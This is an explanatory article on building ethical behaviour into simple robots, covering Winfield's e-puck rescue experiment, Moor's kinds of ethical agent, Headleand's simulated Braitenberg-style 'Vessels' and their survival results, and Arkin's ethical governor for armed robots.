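# Building ethical behaviour into simple robots with rules and simulation

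## What it means for a simple robot to behave ethically

Machine ethics, a field between computer science and philosophy, studies how to build machines whose conduct towards people and other machines meets moral standards. One branch works with very simple machines, either small mobile robots or simulated agents with only a few possible actions. These machines do not understand morality, but researchers have made some of them act in ways an onlooker might call considerate.

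In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) ran an experiment with e-pucks, a type of small wheeled robot. One robot drives across an arena towards a goal while a second heads for a hole in the floor. The first robot leaves its route and cuts in front of the second, which swerves away from the hole. The first then continues to its goal.

The designers had to supply several things to make the rescue possible. A tracking system in the laboratory provided the location of the hole and the other robot's direction, because the rescuing robot's own sensors served only to avoid obstacles at short range. The robot also needed a set of movements to choose from and a simulation of the arena to predict where each movement would lead for both robots. Finally, it needed a rule that could put the other robot's safety ahead of its own, because without one it would have kept driving even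 after predicting the other robot's fall.

The second robot was a proxy human, a robot that stands in for a person in an experiment. The hole was virtual, a patch of ordinary floor that the tracking system reported to the first robot and that the second could not sense. This setup makes trials safe and easy to repeat. It also makes the "person" unusually easy to predict, because the proxy was programmed only to drive straight ahead and avoid obstacles. The rescue worked only because the proxy swerved when something got in its way. A pedestrian might stop, or step around the robot and walk on into the hole. Trials with proxy humans can test whether the robot's methods for predicting outcomes and choosing actions work, but they give little evidence about how people would respond.

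In this work, a robot behaves ethically if it acts as if it were a moral agent. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) described the engineering task this way in *Why Machine Ethics?* and deferred the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical. That question is still disputed, but an engineer can build and test the robot at the hole without settling it.

### Sensing, deciding and acting

A mobile robot runs a loop in which it reads its sensors, decides what to do, and sends commands to its motors. The robots in the arena carried out their actions at ten steps a second. Action selection is the part of the control program that picks the next action from those available.

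The simplest way to do this is to let the current sensor readings fix the action. If $s$ stands for the readings and $a$ for the action, the controller is just a function:

$$a = f(s)$$

A robot of this kind is a reactive agent. Its sensors drive its motors directly, and it has no plan and no model of the world. *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) gives Rodney Brooks's behaviour-based robots as the well-known example. Their local sensors and processors trigger simple behaviours without building up a picture of the surroundings. The proxy human in the arena was almost purely reactive.

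A planning controller puts a prediction between sensing and acting. It has a model $M$, which estimates the situation that would follow if the robot took action $a$ in situation $s$, and a score $V$ for how good that situation would be. From the set $A$ of available actions it takes the one with the best predicted result:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} V(M(s, a))$$

Prediction takes time, and a wrong model can lead to a wrong choice, but the robot can act on a danger before it arrives, such as a fall that is still some seconds away. Many robots combine planning with reacting. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a standard controller with three layers. The top layer sets goals, such as delivering a package. The middle layer turns each goal into tasks, such as picking up an object, and the bottom layer turns each task into motor movements. The bottom layer can be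 quite reactive while the top layer plans.

The two formulas also show where a designer can build in ethical behaviour. In a reactive agent, the designer can change only $f$, so any considerate behaviour has to come from how the sensors connect to the motors. In a planning controller, the designer can remove actions from $A$ or change $V$ so that harm to others lowers the score. A separate module that does either job, or that replaces the chosen action with another, is an ethical layer. If it can only block or restrict actions, it is a governor. Winfield first outlined his design as something like a governor. In Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), he proposed that a robot generate its possible next actions, test each in an internal model and inhibit the unsafe ones, after which the ordinary action selection would choose among the rest. He argued that extending the test to a nearby human's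 safety was a surprisingly easy next step.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, introduced the standard terms for describing how far a machine goes towards being ethical. Moor (2006) distinguished four kinds of agent and restated them for a general audience three years later.

- Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. The robot camel jockeys of Qatar are an example, because they reduce the exploitation of children as riders.
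- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into their design. A robot that halts when a person walks in front of it belongs here.
- Explicit ethical agents represent ethical considerations and choose their actions by them. The robot that heads off its neighbour at the hole is a candidate.
- Full ethical agents also make ethical judgements, and they have the consciousness, intentionality and free will that people normally ascribe to one another. No robot qualifies. Moor's prime example is a normal adult human.

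This scheme does not use "ethical" as a term of praise. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor counts a computer that a virus has turned into a spam sender as an implicit unethical agent, one whose unethical behaviour is built in.

The distinction between implicit and explicit agents matters most for simple robots, and it depends on what happens inside the machine. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, repeat Moor's comparison with chess. A chess program represents the board, works out the legal moves and computes a good one, and an explicit ethical agent would do the same with ethical principles. An observer can't tell which kind of agent a robot is from its path alone. A robot wired to steer towards anything that moves near a hole might follow much the same path as the rescuing robot, but it would have no representation of harm, and Moor's scheme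 would class it as implicit.

Most machine ethics research aims at explicit agents. Moor recommended them as the target because full agents might never exist and implicit ones are not enough, and Zhong and colleagues give them as the focus of their survey. Winfield claims to have built one. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), he argued that a robot is reasoning about ethics if it simulates the consequences of its actions and then applies safety and ethical rules to choose between them. The claim holds on the short definition, since the robot represents harm and ranks its actions by it. But Moor also expected explicit agents to handle a variety of situations and find reasonable resolutions when principles conflict, and in 2009 he still considered a sophisticated one futuristic. A robot with one fixed rule about harm, in one arena, is a minimal example of an explicit agent.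 Experiments that connect sensors directly to motors are meant to produce only implicit agents.

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 48 ethical machines in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*. They object that Moor never defines a moral agent, so even an autopilot's status as an agent is open to debate. They also find that Moor's four kinds of agent don't help distinguish one technical design from another.

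### Ethical theories and design routes

A designer has to base a robot's ethical behaviour on some view of what makes an action right, and three families of theory dominate. In consequentialism, an action is right if it brings about the best outcome, usually the most well-being overall. In duty-based ethics, or deontology, an action is right if it follows the moral rules or duties that apply. In virtue ethics, an action is good if it shows good character in the agent, such as courage or benevolence.

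Tolmeijer and colleagues illustrate consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics with a woman on the subway who helps an elderly man being harassed by teenagers. The consequentialist approves because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement. The deontologist approves because the woman fulfilled a duty to help people in distress, and the virtue ethicist approves because she was brave and kind.

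The robot at the hole would satisfy the first two in a similar way. Virtue ethics fits it badly, because a machine probably has no character, and even many good actions can't establish a virtue unless the reasons behind them are clear. Tolmeijer and colleagues report that researchers have seldom tried to implement virtue ethics.

Consequentialism appeals to roboticists because a simulation can estimate an action's consequences. Winfield showed the 2014 work to the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who judged the robot's ethics to be essentially consequentialist. She added that almost any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. If so, the robot takes account of one kind of moral consideration, which is much less than choosing the right action all things considered.

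A second choice is how to build ethics into the machine. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) set out the distinction the field still uses. In top-down design, the engineer translates a theory or a code of rules into the control program. In bottom-up design, the engineer sets up conditions in which acceptable behaviour can develop through learning or artificial evolution, and rewards or selects the agents that do well. Hybrid designs combine the two.

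Top-down systems are more predictable because they follow guidelines written in advance. Their weak point is translating those guidelines into a program, because people rarely state moral knowledge precisely enough and meaning can get lost. Bottom-up systems need no complete theory, but they may learn the wrong rule, or one that fails outside the training conditions. Wallach adds that evolution and learning are slow even when a computer runs many generations in a few seconds, and that nobody has a clear account of what goal an evolving moral agent should have.

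Wallach also calls Brooks's reactive robots bottom-up, although they need not learn anything. Here "bottom-up" means building complex behaviour from simple parts, and the engineer may be the one who learns, by adjusting those parts.

### Asimov's laws as a test code

The code of rules that appears most often in experiments with simple robots comes from fiction. Isaac Asimov introduced his three laws of robotics in short stories of the 1940s. In substance they are:

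1. A robot must not injure a human being, nor let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey the orders that humans give it, unless an order conflicts with the first law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, provided that this conflicts with neither of the other laws.

The laws put human safety above obedience, and obedience above the robot's survival. Programmers often implement such an order as strict priority, in which a lower rule counts only when the options are equal under all the higher rules.

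According to Nallur, researchers generally accept that Asimov's laws are unsuitable for real robots. Asimov based his plots on the laws' failures, which arose when laws conflicted or people gave competing orders. In 1985 he added a law about harm to humanity as a whole, but the dilemmas remained. Moor points out that a robot that strictly followed the first law might have to roam the world preventing harm, or might block its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk.

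Asimov's laws are convenient for experiments because they are short and widely known, so readers can check whether the robot did what the laws require. A laboratory can also measure whether the proxy human reached the hazard, whether the robot carried out the order, and whether the robot stayed safe. Because the laws rank these outcomes, an experimenter can set two against each other and know in advance which should take priority. Winfield and colleagues used the laws this way. They noted that their robot's rule matched the first law remarkably well, but said that this did not make the robot ethical in any sense an ethicist might accept. They described a route towards a "minimally ethical" robot.

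Surveys classify the ethics of Asimov's laws differently. Zhong and colleagues class a robot that follows them as a rule-based, deontological system, while Nallur treats them as the most straightforward consequentialist framework. Both descriptions are partly right, because the laws are written as duties but the first one forbids an outcome, harm to a human. A robot cannot avoid allowing that harm through inaction unless it has some way to tell that the harm is coming.

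### Simulation outside the robot and inside it

Simulation does two different jobs in this research, and the word alone does not show which one an author means.

The first use of simulation is as a test world. Researchers write a program that contains an environment and some agents, run it, and study what the agents do. Roboticists have long used simulators this way to develop and even evolve controllers before trying them on hardware. The agents may be entirely reactive, and they don't use the simulation themselves.

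The second job is internal simulation, in which the robot, while operating, runs a model of itself, its surroundings and other agents to predict what each action would lead to. Winfield calls the module that runs this model and evaluates the results the consequence engine. The same software can be used for either job. The rescuing robot's model used Stage, an ordinary open-source robot simulator, which ran on a laptop and exchanged data with the robot over a wireless link. Some systems do both jobs at once. Winfield and colleagues cite a swarm of wheeled robots that each carried a simulator, evolved new controllers inside it, and replaced the live controller about once a minute.

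An unrealistic test world leads the researcher to a wrong conclusion, which trials on real robots may correct, whereas an unrealistic internal simulation makes the robot pick a wrong action immediately. Results from one setting do not carry over to the other without further work, and few results from real machines are available for comparison. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two earlier efforts to equip physical robots with moral principles, one of them Winfield's own. Most other work had been theoretical or had stayed in simulation.

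### The frame problem

A robot that weighs consequences must decide which facts and consequences to consider, and the difficulty of doing so is called the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Frame Problem*, separates a narrow version from a broad one. The narrow version is a problem in logic. A program that describes an action's effects in formal statements must also find a way to establish the countless things that the action leaves unchanged. For example, when the robot turns right, the hole and the walls stay where they are. The broad version is the problem of how a reasoner can limit itself to what is relevant without first examining everything that is not. Chow (2013) describes it as the problem of drawing a frame around the information a cognitive system will consider, and notes that authors have interpreted it in many ways.

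Internal simulation handles the narrow version of the frame problem fairly well. In a simulated arena, an object that nothing touches stays put without anyone having to specify that it does. The broad version remains, because someone still has to decide what the simulation contains, how many seconds ahead it runs, and which results count as harm. This is a serious problem for moral decisions because the consequences of an action have no natural end. Allen, Wallach and Smit gave that as a reason why some ethical principles may not be effectively computable.

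In the experiments with simple robots, the designers decide in advance what the robot can take into account. They programmed the rescuing robot's model of the arena to include a hole, a goal and other robots, and the robot could not respond to changes that the model left out. Wallach calls such conduct "operational morality", in which the designer of a simple system with a limited context can foresee the options and program a suitable response to each. Allen and colleagues describe the result as a bounded morality, inoffensive as long as every situation fits what the designers predicted. A reactive agent is even more limited, since it considers no consequences and responds only to what its sensors detect at that moment.

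## Moral behaviour from direct links between sensors and motors

Christopher Headleand's doctoral thesis at Bangor University, *Simulating Ethical Behaviour in Virtual Characters* (2016), used reactive agents to look for the simplest mechanism that an observer might call ethical. The agents are simulated machines that gather around a charging light. Some take a place and keep it, while others give theirs up. Headleand adapted the design from a thought experiment that was then about thirty years old.

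### Braitenberg's vehicles

In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a series of small carts. The simple ones have two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, each driving one wheel. A wire runs from each sensor to a motor, so the strength of the light changes the speed of the wheel. When one wheel spins faster than the other, the cart turns towards the slower wheel.

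Let $s_L$ and $s_R$ be the readings of the left and right sensors, $v_L$ and $v_R$ the speeds of the left and right wheels, and $k$ a constant. In a type 2 vehicle, more light makes a motor run faster. Vehicle 2a connects each sensor to the wheel on its own side:

$$v_L = k s_L, \qquad v_R = k s_R$$

A lamp ahead and to the left gives the left sensor more light, so the left wheel speeds up and the cart turns right, away from the lamp. Vehicle 2b has the same parts but its wires cross, so that $v_L = k s_R$ and $v_R = k s_L$. The same lamp speeds up its right wheel, and the cart turns towards the lamp and accelerates until they collide. Smart (2020), in *Planet Braitenberg*, recalls Braitenberg's suggestion that people watching these carts will call 2a a coward and 2b aggressive.

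In a type 3 vehicle, more light makes a motor run slower. The motors need a constant drive $v_0$ that keeps them turning in the dark, because otherwise, as the teaching text *Ch6 Braitenberg Vehicles* points out, the light would have nothing to slow down. Vehicle 3a again connects each sensor to its own side:

$$v_L = v_0 - k s_L, \qquad v_R = v_0 - k s_R$$

A lamp on the left slows the left wheel, so the cart turns towards the lamp. Both readings rise as it gets closer, and it stops where $k s$ equals $v_0$. Braitenberg called this behaviour love. Vehicle 3b has crossed wires, so it turns away from the lamp and speeds up as the light fades, and he called it an explorer.

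Braitenberg, who knew that the wiring contained no love, wanted to show that a builder can get lifelike behaviour from a very simple mechanism, while someone who sees only the behaviour will tend to imagine a complicated one. *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, Shalizi's 1997 review of the book, calls this the law of "uphill analysis and downhill synthesis", meaning that designing a mechanism that does something is easier than finding out how nature does it. Behaviour is also poor evidence of mechanism because, as the Brown University course notes *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"* explain, several different machines can produce the same behaviour. A working model is therefore only a candidate explanation of the real thing, as Smart notes.

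The book goes on to describe more complex vehicles, for fourteen types in all. Headleand suggests that type 11, which learns what other vehicles will tolerate, follows something like a code of duties, and that type 14 could be seen as an ethical egoist. But as Shalizi observes, Braitenberg never explicitly discusses altruism.

### The Two Lights experiment

Headleand called his machines Vessels, partly to distinguish them from Braitenberg's vehicles. A Vessel runs on solar power. It charges only near a strong white light, called the resource, and its battery slowly drains everywhere else. It counts as dead when the battery is flat. It also carries a lamp on its back, the valence light, which glows blue for "pleasure" and red for "pain". The experiment's name refers to these two lights.

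The colour of the valence light depends on a welfare value $V$ between -1 and +1. Being close to the resource raises it, and so does a battery that is more than half full. A battery below half lowers it, as does a knock from another Vessel. The thesis prints this formula:

$$V = \left(\frac{d-r}{R-r} \times 0.5\right) + (p - 0.5) - b$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the resource, $R$ is the greatest distance at which a Vessel can charge, and $r$ is the distance below which getting closer brings no further benefit. The battery level $p$ runs from 0 to 1, and $b$ is 0.5 if another Vessel has hit this one and 0 if not.

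The formula has a mistake in it. Its first term is 0 at distance $r$ and grows to 0.5 at distance $R$, so it rewards a Vessel for being far from the light, although Headleand writes that pleasure increases with closeness. One of his screenshots shows what the program probably did. The Vessels packed around the light have a welfare of 1, whereas the printed formula gives a Vessel at distance $r$ no more than 0.5 even with a full battery. Reversing the top of the fraction fits both the text and the screenshot:

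$$V = \left(\frac{R-d}{R-r} \times 0.5\right) + (p - 0.5) - b$$

The fraction has to stay between 0 and 1, so that a Vessel out of range simply gets nothing from this term.

Suppose $r$ is 1 unit and $R$ is 6 units, and a Vessel with a 90% charge sits 2 units from the light. The corrected formula gives it a welfare of $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$. If the Vessel drifts to the edge of the charging zone with the same charge, its welfare falls to 0.4. Under the printed formula, it would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. A knock lowers welfare by 0.5 in either case.

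Headleand also presented the Vessels at a 2016 computing conference in *Towards ethical robots*, a paper written with Llyr Ap Cenydd and William Teahan that won a best-paper award. Its abstract names only egoism and altruism and contains no formula, so the case for the correction rests on the thesis's text and screenshot.

Headleand ran the experiment in NetLogo, a programming environment for simulating many agents at once. Each run put 15 Vessels of one type into a square world with one, two or three lights as resources. The world was 26 units wide, and a Vessel that left by one edge reappeared at the opposite one. Every combination of Vessel type and number of lights ran 200 times, for 10,000 time steps each. A Vessel is one unit across, and its light sensors reach five units. Vessels have no mass and can't push each other, so one that runs into another stops until the way is clear.

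### Egoist, hedonist, utilitarian, altruist

The egoist is essentially vehicle 3a. Its light sensors steer it to the nearest resource, where it stops and charges. It cannot detect other Vessels, so it stays put even when it is blocking one that has almost run out of power. Egoists died in two main ways. Some arrived late and found the light blocked by parked Vessels. Others met head-on in the open and stood there until their batteries ran out. Egoists also kept heading for the nearest light even when it was full and another had room.

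The hedonist adds four bump sensors that act directly on the motors. A knock from behind drives the Vessel forward, a knock on the side turns it away, and a knock in front puts it into reverse. Headleand describes this as reducing pain. It seems courteous to an onlooker, because a parked Vessel moves to make room when nudged.

With a single light, the hedonists sorted themselves into what he called an inner circle and outsiders. The first to arrive settled next to the light with full welfare and hardly moved. Later arrivals twitched and circled around them with a welfare of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. Occasionally one found a gap, pushed in and came to rest, and the Vessel it displaced began to twitch and circle. Only outsiders died. The program has no rule about rank and all 15 Vessels are identical, so the two groups come entirely from the order of arrival.

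The welfare value sets the colour of the lamp but has no influence on how egoists and hedonists move. The hedonist only has reflexes that tend to keep it near the light and away from collisions, so it doesn't calculate how to maximise its pleasure.

In the utilitarian, welfare starts to affect movement. Headleand added a colour sensor, the "empathy sensor", to the top of the Vessel. It detects the surrounding red and blue light, including light from the Vessel's own lamp. Red light increases power to the motors and blue light reduces it, so a Vessel keeps moving among badly charged neighbours and comes to rest among well-charged ones. The signal affects the Vessel's speed but does not steer it.

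In the simulation, a weighted average replaces the coloured light. Let $h_i$ be the welfare of Vessel $i$, $d_i$ its distance, and $m$ the range of the sensor, which is five units. Then

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{d_i}{m}, \qquad \text{empathy} = \frac{\sum_i w_i h_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A Vessel is at distance zero from itself, so its own weight is 1, the highest possible.

The Vessel from the earlier example, with a welfare of 0.8, now has three neighbours. Neighbour A is 1 unit away with a welfare of -0.6, B is 3 units away with -0.2, and C is 1 unit away with 0.9. Their weights are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8.

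$$\frac{1(0.8) + 0.8(-0.6) + 0.4(-0.2) + 0.8(0.9)}{1 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.8} = \frac{0.96}{3.0} = 0.32$$

The result is positive, so the motors slow down and the Vessel stays where it is. If C drives away and both A and B fall to -1, the average drops to about -0.18 and the Vessel starts to move.

When there were several lights, the utilitarians spread out among them. A Vessel would leave a crowded light, usually with enough charge to reach the next one. When there was only one light, they first formed the same inner and outer groups as the hedonists. Then the inner Vessels' batteries filled up while the outer Vessels' ran down, until the inner Vessels drove outwards and the outer ones took their places. This exchange went on for the whole run. Headleand compared it to emperor penguins taking turns in the warmth of a huddle.

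To make an altruist, he proposed putting a shield between the Vessel's lamp and its empathy sensor, so that the sensor would not pick up the Vessel's own colour. He admitted that a shield could hardly block all the light and suggested coded infrared or radio instead. He also proposed adjustable resistors for the red and blue signals. A Vessel that ignores blue is "charitable" and responds only to distress, while one that ignores red is "elitist" and relaxes among the well-off. The simulated altruist was charitable, as it left itself out of the average and counted only neighbours with a welfare of 0 or less.

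That makes two changes from the utilitarian, and the example shows they can have different effects. If the Vessel leaves out only itself, the average is $0.16 / 2.0 = 0.08$ and it still stays. If it also ignores the contented neighbour C, the average is $-0.56 / 1.2$, or about -0.47, and it gives up its place. (If C were absent, leaving itself out would be enough to make it give up its place.) Headleand attributes the altruist's very different results to the Vessel ignoring itself, but he reports no agent with just one of the two changes, so the results can't show which mattered more.

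The altruists left the light as soon as a Vessel with low welfare came near, and many ran out of power on the way to another light or back to the same one.

### Who survived

The thesis reports the average number of survivors out of 15:

| Vessel | One light | Two lights | Three lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 7.2 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Hedonist | 10.0 | 10.7 | 11.4 |
| Utilitarian | 11.5 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
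| Altruist | 4.9 | 6.3 | 7.4 |

The order is the same with one, two and three lights, which suggests that it does not depend on a particular level of scarcity. Headleand concludes that a community does best when its members value their neighbours, but not at their own expense. He also sees some support for philosophers who call altruism destructive, at least among agents this simple.

His conclusion fits the utilitarian's results but not the hedonist's. The hedonist has no information about its neighbours' welfare, and he calls it essentially an egoist. Yet with one light, the bump sensors alone raised survival by 2.8 Vessels, and the empathy sensor added another 1.5. With two lights the gains were 1.9 and 1.5, and with three lights both were 2.4. A large part of the apparent benefit of consideration therefore comes from the Vessels' ability to free themselves when stuck.

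The egoist's poor results have a similar explanation. Headleand writes that the number of surviving egoists is proportional to the number of lights, but tripling the lights produced only a quarter more survivors. Two Vessels stuck head-on in the open will die however many lights there are. A sensible selfish agent would back up, so these deaths are weak evidence about selfishness, because they result from missing sensors and from a simulation in which colliding Vessels stop.

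BBC News' *Meet the 'ethical' robots that behave like penguins* quotes Headleand as saying that some of the altruists "were sacrificing themselves to save others". Some altruists may have helped a neighbour by leaving their place. But a population of altruists ended up with fewer survivors than a population of egoists, so these departures cannot generally have saved one Vessel for each one lost. The Vessel that took over a place was also an altruist, and it left when the next needy one arrived.

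### Altruism with a threshold

Headleand then built an agent that is altruistic only when this does not threaten its own existence. He started from what he calls a value system, a ranked set of responses with exceptions, and gave Asimov's laws as an example. His own system has two rules. A Vessel must preserve its own existence, and it must not stop another from preserving itself unless giving way would conflict with the first rule. This system ranks self-preservation first, whereas Asimov ranked it last.

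No Vessel stores or consults these rules. A relay connects the empathy sensor while the Vessel's own welfare is positive and disconnects it when welfare falls below zero. In Moor's terms, the Vessel is still an implicit ethical agent.

The corrected welfare formula helps explain why the switch works. For a Vessel out of range of the light, the distance term is zero, so without a collision $V = p - 0.5$. It stops responding to its neighbours when its battery is half empty and heads for the light with the other half in reserve, whereas the ordinary altruist kept no such reserve. At the brightest spot $V = p$, so even a Vessel with little charge will give way there, but it becomes self-interested again once it is far enough from the light. The Vessels took turns, and almost all of them survived, with an average of 14.1 survivors with one light, 14.2 with two and 14.8 with three.

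Headleand says that a Vessel with negative welfare becomes an egoist, but the relay disconnects only the empathy sensor. In his design, the altruist is a modified utilitarian and the utilitarian is a modified hedonist, so the bump sensors should still work. The threshold agent should therefore be compared with the hedonist, which had 10.0 survivors under one light, and it clearly beats that too.

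He also tested two variants with different switching thresholds. The "Egoist Bias" Vessel, with the threshold at -0.3, averaged 13.2, 13.6 and 14.1 survivors with one, two and three lights. The "Altruistic Bias" Vessel, with the threshold at +0.3, averaged 12.6, 12.9 and 13.4. These names seem to be the wrong way round, because if a Vessel is altruistic whenever its welfare exceeds the threshold, a lower threshold makes it altruistic more of the time. Either the names or the signs could be wrong, so the figures are weak evidence about which direction of bias is worse.

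Headleand considers the effect of the bias minor and thinks the ability to switch matters more than the exact switching point. That is reasonable for survivors, since all three versions outperform the utilitarian with one and two lights. With three lights, however, the "Altruistic Bias" Vessel's 13.4 is slightly below the utilitarian's 13.8. The number of deaths also changes a good deal. With one light, an average of 0.9 Vessels died when the threshold was zero, against 1.8 and 2.4 in the variants. With three lights, the figures were 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6.

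### Whether the survivors behaved ethically

Survival is a doubtful measure of ethics. Headleand admits that it is not ideal and says he used it because he could count it. Counting survivors across the whole group already applies a consequentialist standard. If the standard were whether each Vessel put the others first, the altruists would pass and the threshold agents would often fail. Headleand makes much the same objection to Winfield's experiment with the hole, where an egoist robot would fail merely for following a different ethical theory. A fixed charging timetable, which few people would call ethical, might also keep all 15 Vessels alive.

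Each Vessel also matches its theory only loosely. A philosophical utilitarian gives everyone's welfare equal weight. The utilitarian Vessel gives itself the most weight and gives none to Vessels more than five units away, and Headleand acknowledges that this Vessel always has some preference for its own needs. It also doesn't compare the results of possible actions. It speeds up or slows down according to the current average, and whether that improves anyone's welfare depends on where the Vessels are.

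The penguin comparison shows how easily an onlooker can read too much into a pattern. Emperor penguins huddle to save energy during a fast of 105 to 115 days, according to *Modeling Huddling Penguins*. *Penguin huddling* (2023) cites an observation that birds from the centre end up on the side most exposed to the wind and then move up along the flanks, which resembles the utilitarian Vessels trading places. But the model in *Thermal convection in huddling emperor penguins* (2025) mainly assumes that each bird tends to move along the temperature gradient. With any wind, a simulated huddle of 500 birds then starts to circulate in two large loops, without any need for warm birds to respond to the needs of cold ones. Behavioural ecologists have long debated whether animals gather out of cooperation or self-interest, as *A novel coupled fluid-behavior model for simulating dynamic huddle formation*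 explains. Watching the animals move doesn't resolve that debate, though for the Vessels anyone can look up the wiring.

Other simulations show that the behaviour of Braitenberg-style agents depends heavily on their surroundings. In *Braitenberg Vehicles as Developmental Neurosimulation*, Dvoretskii, Gong and colleagues (2020) put large groups of simple vehicles around a stimulus. The vehicles could not detect one another but still formed clusters. At some starting densities, the clusters jammed and almost stopped, whatever the individual wiring was meant to do. The paper describes these patterns without measuring them, so it supports only a general caution about crowding.

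In *Go Big or Go Home*, Sanoubari (2026) simulated e-puck robots in a one-metre arena, with a light as the predator. A robot near the light turned away and sent out a call. If another robot answered, both switched to attacking the light. Sanoubari suggests that observers might interpret these behaviours as fear, aggression and logic. The 60 one-minute runs used groups of three or ten robots and three call ranges. Every robot joined the attack in all runs when the call reached the whole arena, in 35% of runs when it reached half a metre, and in none when it reached ten centimetres. The control program stayed the same apart from the range setting. In groups of ten, 83% of robots joined the attack, compared with 63% in groups of three, the reverse of what Sanoubari had predicted.

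Headleand varied the number of lights but always used 15 Vessels and a sensor range of five units. He chose 15 by trial because it allowed interaction without overcrowding the world. The four types might do about equally well in a nearly empty world, since blocking would be rare. If the world were very crowded, a utilitarian trying to leave the light might be unable to get out.

All the runs also used Vessels of a single type, with lamps that accurately showed their welfare. A Vessel whose lamp always glowed red would tend to keep its utilitarian neighbours moving and might take the places they left. People and most robots don't display their welfare, so a physical version would need another way to detect it, which may be much harder than responding to it.

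### Headleand's answers

Despite the names of his Vessels, Headleand told BBC News that the robots are not ethical but can behave in a way that appears so to an observer. He added that if something looks and quacks like a duck, he will accept it as a duck for the purposes of a simulation. In his thesis, he calls an action "ethic-like" if it appears ethical, whether or not there is a genuine ethical concern behind it. He wanted to create believable characters for films and games, where appearance matters most. The objection that the ethics exists only in the observer's perception has little force there, but it matters much more for a robot that has to protect someone.

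He accepts that agents built this way are hard to predict, and says that even these simple Vessels surprised him. He replies that this rules them out only if an ethical agent must be infallible, and people are not infallible either. But people can usually give some account of what they did, while a Vessel keeps no reasons anyone could examine. He concedes elsewhere in the thesis that bottom-up designs can lose clarity when someone has to justify an action afterwards.

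Headleand's most ambitious claim is that the reactive approach can sidestep the frame problem, the difficulty of deciding which facts and consequences to consider. It does in one sense, because a Vessel works out no consequences and so never has to decide how far ahead to look or which effects to ignore. But Headleand still had to decide what was relevant when he chose the sensors. The egoist got no information about other Vessels, so it jammed. The altruist got none about its own battery, so it gave up its place even when its charge was too low to do so safely. Each time, he watched the agents fail, worked out what was missing and added a part. This method can work in a small world with one kind of danger, where a designer can see what goes wrong and try again. A new kind of danger would need a new sensor and a new wire, and a Vessel cannot discover that it needs them.

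Headleand also admits a large gap between "ethical insects" and anything human. He found the threshold agents' movements robotic because the agents switched abruptly between two kinds of behaviour. He suggested blending the behaviours, and in later chapters he gave his characters simulated emotions and asked human observers to judge them.

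## Rules that forbid actions and duties that rank them

Headleand's Vessels store no rules, so nobody can look up what a Vessel will not do. Other designers put written rules in an ethical layer. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, built one that blocks actions in order to keep armed robots within the laws of war. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built one that ranks actions to help a care robot choose what to do next.

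### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's group developed the ethical governor between 2008 and 2012 with funding from the US Army Research Office. It is named after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe it in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* as a bolt-on component between the robot's controller and its actuators, the parts that move the robot and release its weapons. The controller proposes an action, and the robot cannot use lethal force unless the governor permits it.

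The rules come from the laws of war and from a mission's rules of engagement, the orders that define when soldiers may use force. Each rule is either a prohibition or an obligation, and has a plain description for the human operator and a logical form for the machine. One prohibition protects cultural property, such as buildings devoted to religion, art or science. It applies when the robot has identified a target and that target is close to a cultural landmark.

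Each time the controller proposes an action, a module called the evidence generator turns sensor readings, map data and mission orders into short statements that the governor treats as true. The proposal then goes through four tests.

1. **Identification.** The robot's perception has to report how certain it is that the target is an enemy fighter. If the certainty is below the mission's threshold, the robot holds fire and may move to get a better view.
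2. **Prohibitions.** Every prohibition has to come out false, which requires knowing where the target is and what stands near it. If one is true, the governor blocks the attack, reports the rule and asks the robot's planner for an alternative. If the target is wounded or has surrendered, the robot asks friendly forces to take a prisoner.
3. **Obligations.** At least one obligation has to come out true, which requires the mission's orders. Otherwise the robot continues its mission without firing.
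4. **Proportionality.** The expected damage must not be too great for the importance of the target. This requires estimates of what each weapon would do.

Let $E$ be the evidence, $\lambda$ the certainty about the target, $\tau$ the threshold, $F$ the set of prohibitions and $O$ the set of obligations. The governor allows an attack only if

$$\lambda \ge \tau \;\land\; \bigwedge_{f \in F} \neg f(E) \;\land\; \bigvee_{o \in O} o(E) \;\land\; \text{the force is proportionate}$$

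If even one prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack, regardless of any obligation to carry it out. It also blocks an attack that breaks no rule if no order requires it. Arkin described a general scheme of prohibitions, permissions and obligations in an interview with Robohub, but permission alone is not enough for the governor to allow lethal force.

The proportionality test can change how the robot attacks as well as block an attack. It starts with the most effective weapon and considers the positions from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards any position that breaks a prohibition and picks the remaining one that would harm the fewest bystanders. If that harm is still too great, it tries a weaker weapon, and if no weapon meets the limit without breaking a prohibition, the governor blocks the attack. A table sets how much harm to bystanders is allowed, from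 none for the least important targets to a high level for the most important. Arkin's team invented these values for the demonstration.

People also keep some control through an override, which Communications of the ACM describes as working like a big red button. Arkin told the magazine that he did not know whether the US Defense Department would use the system.

### What the simulated missions tested

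The team tested the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. The controller of the simulated unmanned aircraft proposed to attack every enemy it identified, so only the governor could stop an attack. In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside the zone where it may attack. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason to the commander.

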